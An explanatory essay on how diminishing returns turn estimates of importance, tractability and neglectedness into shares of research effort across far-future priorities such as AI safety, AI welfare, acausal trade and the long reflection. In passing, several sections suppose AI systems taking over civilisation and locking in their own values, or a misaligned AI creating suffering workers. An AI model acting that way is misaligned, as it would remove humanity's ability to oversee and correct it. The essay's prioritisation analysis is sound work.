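# How to divide research effort among far-future priorities when returns diminish

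## The question and the terms it needs

Far-future prioritisation is the practice of dividing money and labour among problems whose solution might affect people, or other beings, thousands or millions of years from now. Most of the writing on it comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In a typical case, a funder with a fixed budget, or a group of a dozen researchers, has to choose how much effort to put into each of several projects. These might include trying to prevent AI systems from seizing control of civilisation, protecting AI systems that may themselves be able to suffer, studying cooperation with agents too distant ever to contact, and preparing for a period in which humanity settles what it values before doing anything irreversible.

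There are many candidate priorities. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, and Fin Moorhouse set out ten "grand challenges" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the last of which is "unknown unknowns". Will Aldred, a regular writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how many people starting their careers should study digital minds rather than ordinary AI safety. During the Forum's 2024 debate week on AI welfare, one participant wrote that the right amount of work depends on how important and tractable the problem is relative to its competitors, including acausal trade, and on how far the returns to each kind of work diminish.

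### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A student with six free evenings before two exams faces the same problem on a small scale. Suppose history counts twice as much as chemistry towards the final grade. In either subject the first evening of revision adds 12 points to the exam mark, the second 6, the third 4, and so on downwards. With the history points counted double, the evenings are worth this much:

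| Evening spent on the subject | History | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 12 |
| Second | 12 | 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Sixth | 4 | 2 |

*Importance* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. History is twice as important as chemistry because a perfect mark in it is worth twice as much. *Tractability* is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort, such as a doubling, would solve. The two subjects are equally tractable here, but if the chemistry exam tested something that revision barely improves, its tractability would be low however much the exam counted. An area's *weight* is its importance multiplied by its tractability.

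*Marginal value* is the good that one more unit of effort would do, given the effort already going in. The falling numbers in each column show *diminishing returns*, where each further evening does less than the one before. Writers on prioritisation usually assume *logarithmic returns*, a kind of diminishing returns in which each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress. The student's marks come close to that pattern, since going from one evening to two adds 6 chemistry points and from two to four adds 7.

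The best plan uses the six largest numbers in the table, with four evenings of history and two of chemistry, for a total of 68. An even split yields 66, and six evenings of history would yield only about 59. In this case, a moderate error in the shares lowers the total only slightly, but giving every evening to the more important subject lowers it a good deal.

*Neglectedness* is how little effort a problem already receives. If the student had already spent four evenings on history and none on chemistry, the next evening should go to chemistry, where it would add 12 points, compared with 4.8 in history, even though history would still be the more important subject. Similarly, a person can believe that preventing AI takeover matters far more than AI welfare and still advise the next researcher to work on AI welfare, if thousands of people already work on the first and a few dozen on the second.

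Every number in these comparisons is somebody's judgement, because the far future has no marking scheme like the student's.

### The problems that compete

*AI safety* is the work of keeping AI systems from causing catastrophes. *Alignment* is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. People in the field worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of civilisation against human wishes. AI safety is by far the largest of the areas compared here, and people who propose a share of research effort for a smaller area usually see AI safety as its main competitor.

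*AI welfare* covers the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and the work of protecting those interests if they exist. The term has a loose boundary. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay about where the movement should go as artificial general intelligence approaches, MacAskill lists AI welfare separately from the economic and political rights of AIs and from "AI character". Someone who grouped all three under AI welfare would give it a larger share of research effort, even if they agreed with him about everything else.

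*Digital minds* are minds that run on computers and may have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. The term covers both emulations, which would be working software copies of human brains, and possible successors to today's language models. Because anyone with enough hardware can copy software, digital minds could outnumber biological people many times over. This is a large part of why calculations about the far future include them.

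*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, based on reasoning about each other's decisions. For example, two people with identical habits of thought might sit in sealed rooms, each able to keep a small prize or send the other a large one. Each can infer that the other will reach the same conclusion, and so has a reason to send the prize, although neither choice causes the other. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) applies this reasoning to a universe big enough to contain many agents who think as we do. If we choose to benefit their values, that is evidence that they will choose to benefit ours. The classic example, according to Aldred, is cooperation with civilisations in earlier cycles of a universe that repeatedly collapses and re-expands. He thinks that cosmology is much less likely than eternal inflation, in which new regions of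 space keep forming, but notes that the reasoning also works there, with agents separated by distance instead of time. Decision theorists dispute whether such evidence gives anyone a reason to act.

The *long reflection* is a period in which a secure civilisation works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible decisions. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of the idea. One of them, from the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, describes a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" and gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might wait until the period ends. In Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*, the reflection is the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin "is low and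 stays low", then reflects, and then sets about achieving its potential.

Ord's "stays low" is a demanding condition. A civilisation that runs a one in a thousand risk every year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. A reflection on the proposed scale would need a far smaller annual risk.

In the interviews that MichaelA reproduces, MacAskill describes the long reflection more concretely. He pictures extinction risk reduced almost to zero, much greater intelligence and knowledge than people now have, and perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. Meanwhile, they would commit only to things that look good on nearly any moral view, such as better understanding, more empathy and more cooperation. AI systems could supply arguments, but he would leave the judgement to people, at least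 at first, and he calls it reckless to tell a set of obedient AIs to find out what is right and do it. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* cites proposed lengths from thousands of years up to millions.

In a later essay for Forethought, a research organisation, MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea he calls "viatopia", a state of society from which humanity can steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like. Either way, researchers can only prepare for now, because the reflection itself can't take place until the risks are under control.

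*Lock-in* is an event after which nobody can change some feature of the future. *Is AI welfare work puntable?* (OscarD, 2026) describes the case that matters most for these comparisons, in which an AI or a human group takes over early and fixes its own values in place before any long reflection can begin. Avoiding lock-in does not guarantee that anyone reflects, however. OscarD also describes a future without lock-in in which many powers persist side by side and some send out colonising missions without thinking carefully about AI welfare.

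*Deferral* means leaving a question to later people or AI systems who may answer it better or with less effort. MacAskill's advice on where society should ultimately be heading is to "punt it" to the long reflection. This advice is good only if the later people exist and can still act on what they find, so the risk of lock-in weakens the case for deferral.

### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Longtermists need not put humanity's survival first. Lukas Gloor writes about "downside-focused" values, which in practice recommend making bad outcomes less likely, and people who hold them can still care about the far future above everything else. Critics often state longtermism more starkly. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, the New Republic's review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes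 it as the claim that one's highest duty is to raise the odds, "however slightly", of humanity's survival and spread through space. That definition is too narrow because it leaves out longtermists with downside-focused values.

The argument for the view rests on how many people could live in the future. MacAskill, speaking from memory in one of the interviews, says that Earth has half a billion to a billion years left and that the stars will burn out in a hundred trillion. If the population stayed at its present size and people lived for eighty years, even half a billion years would allow for about six million further populations as large as today's. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of securing that future would then be worth, in expectation, about six times as many lives as there are people alive now. Including other star systems and digital minds would make the figure larger.

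The sum depends on several assumptions that a reader may reject. It counts a future life as equal to a present one, and it adds lives together, which not every moral theory allows (MacAskill himself says only that it is "at least plausible" that morality has such an additive part). It also assumes that somebody today can change the distant future in a foreseeable and lasting way. Most effects of most actions fade, which is why longtermists pay so much attention to extinction and lock-in, whose effects last. Some people will also distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number.

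For those who accept the argument, suffering among AI systems in the next few decades is as bad as it ever was, but it is small beside what might happen over millions of years. A commenter under *Making AI welfare an EA priority requires justifications* therefore argued that a longtermist priority needs "some kind of story for how it improves the long-term future", and that the size and difficulty of a problem do not provide one. Someone who sets longtermism aside can defend AI welfare the way people defend farm animals, by estimating how many beings will suffer soon and how badly. That person and a longtermist who supports AI welfare might hire the same researcher but disagree widely about how many more to hire.

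### Why the answer is a share

A *ranking* puts problems in order, while a *share* is the fraction of the available effort that each one gets. The student's ranking, history first and chemistry second, is correct but doesn't determine whether to spend four evenings on history or all six. After the best plan, the ranking hardly matters, because a seventh evening would add 4.8 points in history or 4 in chemistry. Putting each unit of effort to its best remaining use tends to even out the marginal values in this way.

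If returns did not diminish, a ranking of priorities would be enough, because all effort should then go to the top priority. A ranking would nearly be enough if one problem mattered thousands of times more than the others. MacAskill accepts that his case for widening the movement's interests may look weak to someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely, because for that person almost nothing else matters.

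*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists sixteen illustrative areas, "not in any priority order" and not meant to get equal weight, and then suggests rough percentages. It proposes that perhaps 30 per cent or more of the effective altruism movement's teaching material should cover areas beyond AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health. Perhaps 15 per cent of the movement's people should work mainly outside the classic areas for now, rising to 30 per cent or more. For online debate, the paper suggests spending about 50 per cent on how to make the transition to a society with artificial general intelligence go well, partly because those ideas are fresher and AI attracts more interest anyway. These figures are percentages of different things, so each means little unless we know what it is a percentage of.

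### Whose effort

Who is dividing the effort matters just as much. Suppose the ideal split of the world's effort between two problems is 90 per cent to the first and 10 per cent to the second, but of the thousand people now working on them, 990 work on the first and ten on the second. If a movement adds fifty people, it should send them all to the second problem, which would still have fewer than the ideal 105. The same beliefs therefore imply that the second problem should get 10 per cent of the world's effort but all of the movement's. If the movement copied the world's ideal split, it would send forty-five of its people to the first problem, which already has too many.

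A company that builds AI systems has computing power, engineers and access to its own models as well as money, and it can change how it trains those models, which no outside charity can do. It may also have obligations to the systems it creates, whatever the far-future calculation recommends. For these reasons, a share of a company's resources is not comparable with the same share of a movement's researchers.

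A single person can seldom divide a career between priorities. If a movement of two hundred people gives a tenth of its labour to digital minds, it makes more sense for twenty people to work on the subject full time than for all two hundred to give it four hours a week. Which twenty depends on skill and interest as well as on the calculations. MacAskill says people should work out for themselves where they would do the most good. He also warns that new fields have few organisations or fellowships, so they can absorb only a few newcomers at first, and the earliest arrivals may have to spend their time building places for others to work. He expects most people to follow other careers for now and move across when the field is ready. He remembers AI takeover risk and biological risk being in a similar position around 2014.

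## How diminishing returns turn estimates into shares of effort

### The three-factor formula

The product of importance, tractability and neglectedness is the marginal value of work on a problem, provided that the three factors have these units:

| Factor | Units |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort |
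| Neglectedness | percentage increase in effort ÷ extra researcher |

When the three factors are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra researcher. Suppose that solving a whole problem would do 1,000 units of good, so each per cent is worth 10 units, and that a 1 per cent increase in effort would solve 0.1 per cent of the problem. If 50 people already work on it, one more is a 2 per cent increase, and that person does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. If 500 people already worked on it, the next one would do only 0.2 units. The same formula works for money, with an extra dollar in place of the extra researcher.

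The charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours at first used the three factors informally to choose between causes. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arrived at nearly the same formula by asking how much good extra work does when nobody knows how hard a problem is. He had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they are sound.

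The formula holds for any curve of returns, because each factor is evaluated at the present level of effort. To work out what share of effort a problem should get, we also need to know how marginal value changes as effort grows. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that tractability stays about the same however crowded a problem becomes.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

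Cotton-Barratt considers problems that need to be solved only once and whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving an old mathematical conjecture. He assumes that each problem is completely solved once effort reaches some threshold, and that effort below the threshold achieves nothing. Since nobody knows the threshold, we can only estimate how likely a given amount of effort is to reach it.

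Suppose the work could take anything from one researcher-year to a million, which is a range of six orders of magnitude, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the six. Ten researcher-years of work then have a one in six chance of solving the problem, a hundred have a one in three chance, and a thousand have an even chance. In general, if the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of success by the time effort reaches *z* is

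log(*z*/*x*) ÷ log(*y*/*x*)

Doubling effort covers about 0.30 of an order of magnitude, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301. Over a range of *d* orders, each doubling therefore adds about 0.30/*d* to the chance of success, which is 5 percentage points when *d* is six and 10 when *d* is three. The gain is the same whether effort doubles from one researcher-year to two or from 10,000 to 20,000, although the larger step takes ten thousand times as much work. The value of one more researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the effort already made. With the six-order range, an extra year adds about 0.7 of a percentage point to the chance of success after ten years of work, and about 0.007 after a thousand.

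Cotton-Barratt also suggests that somebody is ignorant enough for the model to apply if they put no more than 30 per cent of the probability on any tenfold range of difficulty. An even spread meets this condition only if it covers at least three and a third orders of magnitude, and a doubling then adds at most about 9 per cent. He admits that real beliefs would look more like a hump than a flat line, but in the example he draws, the flat version is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

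If a thousand researcher-years pass without success, half of the six-order range is gone, and the next doubling has a 10 per cent chance of success instead of 5. The model assumes that a solution exists, so failure raises the odds for the next doubling, even though failure usually makes people less hopeful. In the comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the essay that introduced the model, a reader asked how long to practise a spell from the Harry Potter books before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that if a task may be impossible, one should multiply the value of working on it by the probability that it is possible. Long failure can lower that probability enough to outweigh the better odds.

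The model also fails when people know something about the size of the job. If part of the work is routine and will certainly take 1,000 units of effort, no smaller effort can succeed. If a slow but sure method takes 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that figure. A commenter on a later essay gave the example of Covid. When the disease appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have added an appreciable chance of making one and distributing it to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

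In this model, if present effort is *z* and a solution would yield a benefit *B* each year, one more unit of effort now may bring the solution forward by a year and is worth *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the importance, 1/*z* is the neglectedness and *k* is the tractability. Cotton-Barratt shows that *k* is roughly *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *p* is the probability of success by the time effort has grown from *z* to some higher level *y*. Because of the logarithm, even very large differences in difficulty have a modest effect on tractability. A problem with an even chance of being solved with ten times the present effort is only six times as tractable as one that would need a million times the present effort for the same chance.

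He tries a version of the formula on nuclear fusion. He guesses that annual spending is $5 billion, that a working technology would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Dividing 0.5 × 1,000 by 5 × ln(100) gives a benefit of about $22 for every dollar spent. He concludes that the world may be spending far too little on fusion and that someone should repeat the calculation with better numbers.

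### From one problem to a whole field

AI welfare and acausal trade are fields, each with many questions. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to fields by assuming that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are neither more nor less valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

A field might have ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about ten years each, and ten that take about a hundred. If researchers do the easiest first, the first ten solutions take 10 researcher-years, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort produces about the same number of solutions, and so about the same amount of good. These logarithmic returns describe what the field actually produces, whereas in the single-problem model they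 describe what someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is should expect.

Researchers don't always start with the easiest problems. If they knew every cost and benefit, they would start with the problems that offered the most value for the effort, and if they knew nothing, they might work on everything at once. Cotton-Barratt argues that both extremes still lead to roughly logarithmic returns in the middle of a field's life. To test the case where researchers work on everything at once, he built a spreadsheet of 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. As effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The 100-problem result is further from logarithmic because the model runs out of problems, which concentrates everyone on the few that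 remain. He doubts that this happens much in practice, since new questions usually emerge as a field grows.

The historical evidence loosely fits the pattern. If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its output should grow by the same amount each year. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern. J. W. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, then rose a little. A fall of that size would occur if the number of approvals each year stayed constant while spending grew by 8 per cent a year. It is unclear how much of the decline is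 due to easy discoveries running out. The number of drugs approved is also a poor measure of benefit, and Scannell notes that during the recent rise each new drug had fewer eligible patients.

Where such records exist, researchers can use them to estimate tractability. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, investment in medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, so each 3 per cent increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months, and a doubling would add about 14 months. Nobody has a comparable record for research on acausal trade or the long reflection.

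### The allocation rule

Under logarithmic returns, the marginal value of an area is proportional to *w*/*x*, where *w* is its weight and *x* is the effort it receives. The best split makes *w*/*x* the same everywhere, so effort must be proportional to weight:

share of area *i* = *w*ᵢ ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Suppose 100 researchers are split 90 to 10 between two areas with weights of 3 and 1. Marginal value is 3/90, or 0.033, in the heavier area and 1/10, or 0.1, in the lighter one, so some researchers should move to the lighter area. At 75 to 25, marginal value is 0.04 in both, and no further move helps. By the same rule, the student in the previous section spent four evenings on history and two on chemistry, because history was worth twice as much.

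Neglectedness determines which way to move from the present split, but it doesn't affect the final shares. If the researchers had started at 50 to 50, they should have moved towards the heavier area but ended up at the same 75 to 25. The shares apply to all relevant effort, including past work that is still useful, so an area that is just starting should receive more than its long-run share of new effort until it catches up.

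Many people apply the allocation rule without stating it. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) opens with an imaginary conversation in which Amy says that one cause is 300 times larger than another. Bernard agrees, but says that the larger cause might be 100 times less tractable, so the smaller one should get a third as much money. Kwa disputes Bernard's estimate of tractability, but Bernard is applying the rule when he turns relative weight into relative spending.

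The rule assumes that the benefits of different areas add up, but some multiply, as when a movement's output depends on how many people it has and how skilled they are, and neither is any use without the other. *When causes multiply* argues that resources should then be proportional to output elasticities. An area's elasticity is the percentage by which total output rises when effort in that area rises by 1 per cent. This way of dividing resources has the same form as the rule for logarithmic returns, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

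With logarithmic returns, we can express the harm from a wrong split as an equivalent loss of total effort. If the right split is 90 to 10, a 95 to 5 split is as bad as losing 2 per cent of everyone's effort. A 99 to 1 split is as bad as losing about 13 per cent, and an even split about 31 per cent. It is therefore rarely worth arguing over whether a small area should get 5 or 10 per cent, but it may be well worth arguing over whether it should get 1 or 10 per cent.

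Later sections examine the weights that people have estimated for particular areas. Anyone who thinks that later researchers could do some of an area's work with less effort can lower that area's weight before applying the rule.

### When returns diminish faster or slower

Logarithmic returns are one case of a more general form, in which marginal value is proportional to *w* × *x*^(−*η*) and *η* measures how quickly returns diminish. They correspond to *η* = 1, where doubling an area's effort halves its marginal value. The same doubling lowers marginal value by 29 per cent at *η* = 0.5 and by 75 per cent at *η* = 2. Equalising marginal values as before makes each area's share proportional to *w*^(1/*η*).

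Here is how three areas with weights of 100, 10 and 1 would divide the effort:

| How fast returns diminish | Weight 100 | Weight 10 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*η* = 0.5) | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Logarithmically (*η* = 1) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Quickly (*η* = 2) | 71% | 22% | 7% |

With the same beliefs about what matters and what is tractable, the area with the lowest weight gets anywhere from one researcher in ten thousand to one in fourteen, depending on *η*. Doubling its weight under logarithmic returns would raise its share only from about 0.9 to about 1.8 per cent. Two people who disagree about how much of a movement's effort should go to an unusual cause may therefore disagree mainly about *η*, even if they only discuss the cause's importance.

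Some evidence suggests that *η* is lower in new fields. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total. In new fields it grew with the square root, which corresponds to *η* = 0.5. This finding is a weak basis for a decision because the number of good contributors may not track progress. But if it is right, small new areas can absorb more people before their returns fall off than the logarithmic rule suggests.

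Wagner-Döbler's result also complicates the idea of a fixed share. If returns diminish at different speeds in different areas, the best split depends on how much effort there is to divide. As the total grows, the areas whose returns diminish more slowly should get a larger share.

### A small actor among larger ones

The fifty newcomers in the previous section were too few to bring the neglected problem up to its ideal share, so all of them worked on it. A small actor with enough resources to close such a gap should divide its effort so that the total, including everyone else's effort, matches the ideal split.

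Suppose two areas have weights of 10 and 1, and other people spend 90 units on the heavier area and 1 on the lighter. A foundation has 9 units to give, which brings the total to 100. The ideal split of 100 is about 90.9 to 9.1, so the foundation should give about 0.9 to the heavier area and 8.1 to the lighter. If it applied the weights only to its own budget, it would do nearly the reverse, giving 8.2 to the heavier area and 0.8 to the lighter. With a budget of 8 or less, it should give everything to the lighter area, where the first unit does nine times as much good as it would in the heavier one.

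This method assumes that others won't react to new work, an assumption Cotton-Barratt calls "unresponsive funding". He accepts that new work might instead persuade others that an area is worthwhile, or lead them to cut back because the best opportunities have gone. He expects little reaction at first and perhaps some withdrawal in the long run. If the larger funders withdraw a dollar for every dollar the foundation gives, the foundation has in effect paid for whatever they do with the money they save.

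Small actors can also jointly overfund an area if they don't coordinate. If ten foundations with 9 units each make the same calculation independently, the lighter area ends up with about 82 units, when its ideal share of the new total is about 16. The foundations need to agree on a plan, or at least decide one after another.

### How much tractability can vary

Kwa argues that if returns are logarithmic, most problems must lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. His baseline is a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved when effort doubles. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to reach the same 10 per cent. Kwa thinks that most solvable problems are easier than this, and that a thousandfold increase in effort would give humanity much better than a 10 per cent chance even of founding a colony on Mars. A single doubling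 would more or less solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but important problems like that are rare because somebody has usually solved them already.

If Kwa is right, importance and neglectedness will usually matter more than tractability. He notes that 80,000 Hours' scales allow for differences of eight orders of magnitude in importance, six in neglectedness and four in tractability, and he thinks the range for tractability should be two or three. Bernard's claim that the smaller cause was 100 times more tractable would then put the two causes at opposite ends of that range, so the claim needs a specific reason behind it.

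Kwa lists the reasons that would be enough: a solution may be impossible even in principle, the returns may depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, or nobody may have a plan of attack. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. The lack of a plan is a serious worry for speculative research about the far future, where it is often hard to say what the next researcher would do.

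The argument assumes logarithmic returns, so it can't be evidence for them. Several commenters tested it on cases where that assumption looks doubtful. One imagined a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem, has tried every tool they know and can't get hints or learn anything new. A chance of less than 1 per cent of solving it in the next 100 hours seems reasonable, and that is already near or beyond the bottom of Kwa's range. A defender of the range granted that some problems are like this, but thought a whole academic field is more like a student who can learn new material, and so is less likely to get completely stuck.

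Another commenter suggested that tractability looks similar across problems partly because of how people define them. Fewer than one person in ten is undernourished, but people don't describe world hunger as more than 90 per cent solved. We tend to redefine a problem so that most of it remains unsolved. This doesn't change the value of an extra dollar, as long as we adjust importance along with tractability.

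Combining a broad definition with Kwa's range does cause trouble. For example, supporters of a project to write guidelines for how one company should treat its chatbots might relabel it as work on the welfare of all digital minds that will ever exist. Its importance may then rise a thousandfold. If they assume that tractability can fall by a factor of at most 100, the project will look ten times better, although the work hasn't changed. Most of the added importance belongs to problems that the guidelines would not address.

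### Problems that do not fit the curve

Some problems have roughly linear returns, so each unit of effort achieves about as much as the last until the job is done. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a back garden, where removing each load costs about the same however much has already gone. Neglectedness doesn't matter for such problems, and all the effort should go to whichever job does the most good per dollar. A commenter pointed out that returns diminish even there if everyone comes at once, because only so many lorries fit in a garden.

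80,000 Hours' *Linearity* defends linear returns as a working assumption for choosing careers and causes. It argues that stories about why returns in a particular case should rise or fall steeply are usually weaker evidence than the general pattern. People telling them easily forget, for example, that resources one organisation no longer needs can go to another. Returns can still diminish at a larger scale, because a short piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. The thousandth person to join a field can therefore treat its returns as linear, but a movement deciding whether to send ten people or a thousand can't. The approximation is also less safe for an individual joining a field of five people, since one newcomer increases its size by 20 per cent.

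Some work, like building a bridge, is of little use until it is finished, and the same may be true of some technical problems in AI safety. When people know roughly how much effort such a project needs, the allocation rule works badly. If two equally valuable projects each need ten engineers for a year and only ten engineers are available, an even split finishes neither, so all ten should work on the same project. This is much less of a problem when nobody knows how much effort is needed. Cotton-Barratt's model covers problems that yield value only when solved, and uncertainty about the threshold turns the sudden jump in value into a smooth curve.

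It is a mistake, however, to replace that uncertainty with a single best guess. Suppose a problem will probably take about 1,000 researcher-years, the rest of the world will supply 900, and a movement can add 200. Someone who treats the estimate as exact will conclude that the movement turns certain failure into certain success. If the true figure could lie anywhere from 10 to 100,000, with equal probability for each factor of ten, the movement adds only about 2 percentage points to the chance of success. The same mistake can also discourage useful work. If the rest of the world supplied only 500 researcher-years, someone relying on the exact estimate would conclude that the movement's 200 were worthless, although they would really add nearly 4 points. If the problem is important enough, a few percentage points can justify the whole effort.

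Returns can also increase before they diminish. *Concave and convex altruism* observes that some of the central insights of effective altruism are about concave curves, which flatten as resources grow. An extra dollar does far more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a charitable dollar may go 100 times further in a poor country. Convex curves get steeper, as can happen in a new field. The first researcher may have to find funding, define the questions and persuade others to join before anyone makes much progress, and the tenth may achieve more than the first. Equalising marginal values is then the wrong method, because a field with one struggling researcher can have a low marginal value even though a group of ten would do very well. It is better to compare whole plans, such as funding a group of ten in one field or adding ten people to another. Early work can also be valuable because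 it attracts later funding, and this may bring the expected returns back towards the logarithmic pattern.

The logarithmic formula breaks down for an untouched area, because it gives the first bit of effort infinite marginal value. The simplest fix is to count the useful work that neighbouring fields have already done. If that work is equivalent to *c* units of effort, marginal value becomes *w*/(*c* + *x*), which is finite when *x* is zero. Suppose effort elsewhere is worth 0.1 per unit and a new area has a weight of 1. Without the correction, the area should get 10 units. If philosophy and computer science have already supplied the equivalent of 20 units, the area's first unit is worth only 0.05, so it should get nothing for now.

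### Objections to neglectedness

Some critics think the framework gives neglectedness too much influence. They point out that the percentages in the formula cancel, so anyone who knows all three factors already knows the good done per extra researcher and could have estimated it directly. That is true, and a direct estimate is usually better when one is available. A charity that can say what its next grant would pay for and how much good that would do doesn't need to measure the size of the whole problem or count everyone working on it. The three factors are useful when no such estimate exists, because people often find it easier to judge how bad a problem is and how many others work on it than to guess what the next researcher will achieve.

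Critics also object that neglectedness depends on how we define the problem, since any problem can look neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Helping one particular poor person whom no charity has yet reached is completely neglected, but it is no more valuable than helping another. A subtler error is to measure importance broadly and neglectedness narrowly, for example by counting the benefits of every improvement in how governments make decisions but counting only the people who describe their work that way. The remedy is to use the same definition for both and count all the work that helps, whatever it is called.

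A problem may also be neglected because sensible people have avoided it as hopeless. One of Kwa's commenters investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and could find no organisation working on it, so there was nowhere to send money. This is a reason to look for obstacles before treating neglect as an opportunity. Still, people often choose a field because of their training, interests or local loyalties, without comparing it with the alternatives, and this alone can leave important problems unattended.

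The factors can mislead even when each estimate is reasonable. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be very important but hard (importance 100, tractability 0.01) or unimportant but easy (importance 1, tractability 1). The product is 1 in both cases, so the expected value is 1, but averaging each factor separately and then multiplying gives 50.5 × 0.505, or about 25.5. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* warns that the bias from such correlations has no upper limit and tends to grow with uncertainty. Scoring the factors on a logarithmic scale, as 80,000 Hours does, can cause the opposite error. If a problem's importance is equally likely to be 1 or 10,000, its average score on a base-10 scale is 2, which corresponds to an importance of 100, although the expected importance is about 5,000.

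## Improving the future compared with securing survival

People who want the far future to go well can make civilisation more likely to survive, or improve the future that follows if it does. Longtermists have put most of their effort into survival, mainly by trying to prevent extinction and AI takeover. An essay from 2018 argued for improving the future instead, because the future might contain about as much suffering as happiness. A series of essays from 2025 argued for the same approach because even a happy future might fall far short of what is possible.

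### Moral circle expansion or AI alignment

In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), Jacy Reese Anthis tentatively preferred moral circle expansion to AI alignment as a way of influencing the far future. *Moral circle expansion* means increasing people's concern for sentient beings that now receive little of it, such as farmed animals and, in future, digital minds. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how such concern grows. AI alignment was then probably the favourite method of reducing extinction risk among effective altruists.

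His main premise is that the far future is worth close to nothing in expectation, because its possible horrors roughly cancel its possible joys. Powerful beings have always used weaker ones, and he expects this to continue, whether for labour, experiments, entertainment or threats against rivals. Some of the weaker beings might be programs that mine asteroids and have no faces to show their suffering. He puts the chance that concern never extends to all sentient beings at roughly 5 to 30 per cent, but says he can't justify this estimate.

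If the average future is worth little, making survival more likely achieves little good. 80,000 Hours had already responded that civilisation should survive and keep its options open, because later generations will have more time to study whether it should expand or shrink. Anthis objects that survival keeps the bad options open too. The 80,000 Hours argument works only if later generations are likely to choose well, which is the point in dispute.

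Anthis compares the scale of the two kinds of work by the largest difference each could make. Preventing extinction makes the difference between nothing and whatever future follows, while better values could make the difference between the worst future and the best. If the worst is as bad as the best is good, better values have twice the range. Anthis gives this little weight, because problems often differ by factors of ten or a thousand. He also grants that alignment may do more than prevent extinction, since a misaligned AI might create suffering workers. But his premise that the average future is worth almost nothing implies a gap much larger than twofold, because removing the whole risk of extinction would then gain almost nothing.

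He guesses that alignment is a little more tractable, because technical research seems easier to him than changing a society's attitudes. He calls this the strongest argument against his own view. Alignment researchers had also achieved more by 2018, although they had spent more money.

The choice then depends on how neglected each cause is, which in turn depends on which organisations we count. Anthis knew of only one organisation in effective altruism, his own, that was explicitly trying to expand the moral circle for the sake of the far future, while at least half a dozen worked on alignment. The gap disappears if we include the farmed-animal charities whose methods he favours. Animal Charity Evaluators and its top recommended charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, compared with an estimated $6.6 million for all alignment work. Anthis expected moral circle expansion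 to become more neglected relative to alignment, since everyone has a selfish reason to want AI under control and hardly anyone has one to protect digital minds.

Anthis thinks work on values may not be able to wait until AI is safe, although some people argue that it can. His reasons are that designers might fix an AI's values permanently, or colonising ships might travel too fast for anyone to reach them with revised values. He also doubts that people today can make a deal with later people to work on alignment now in return for their work on values.

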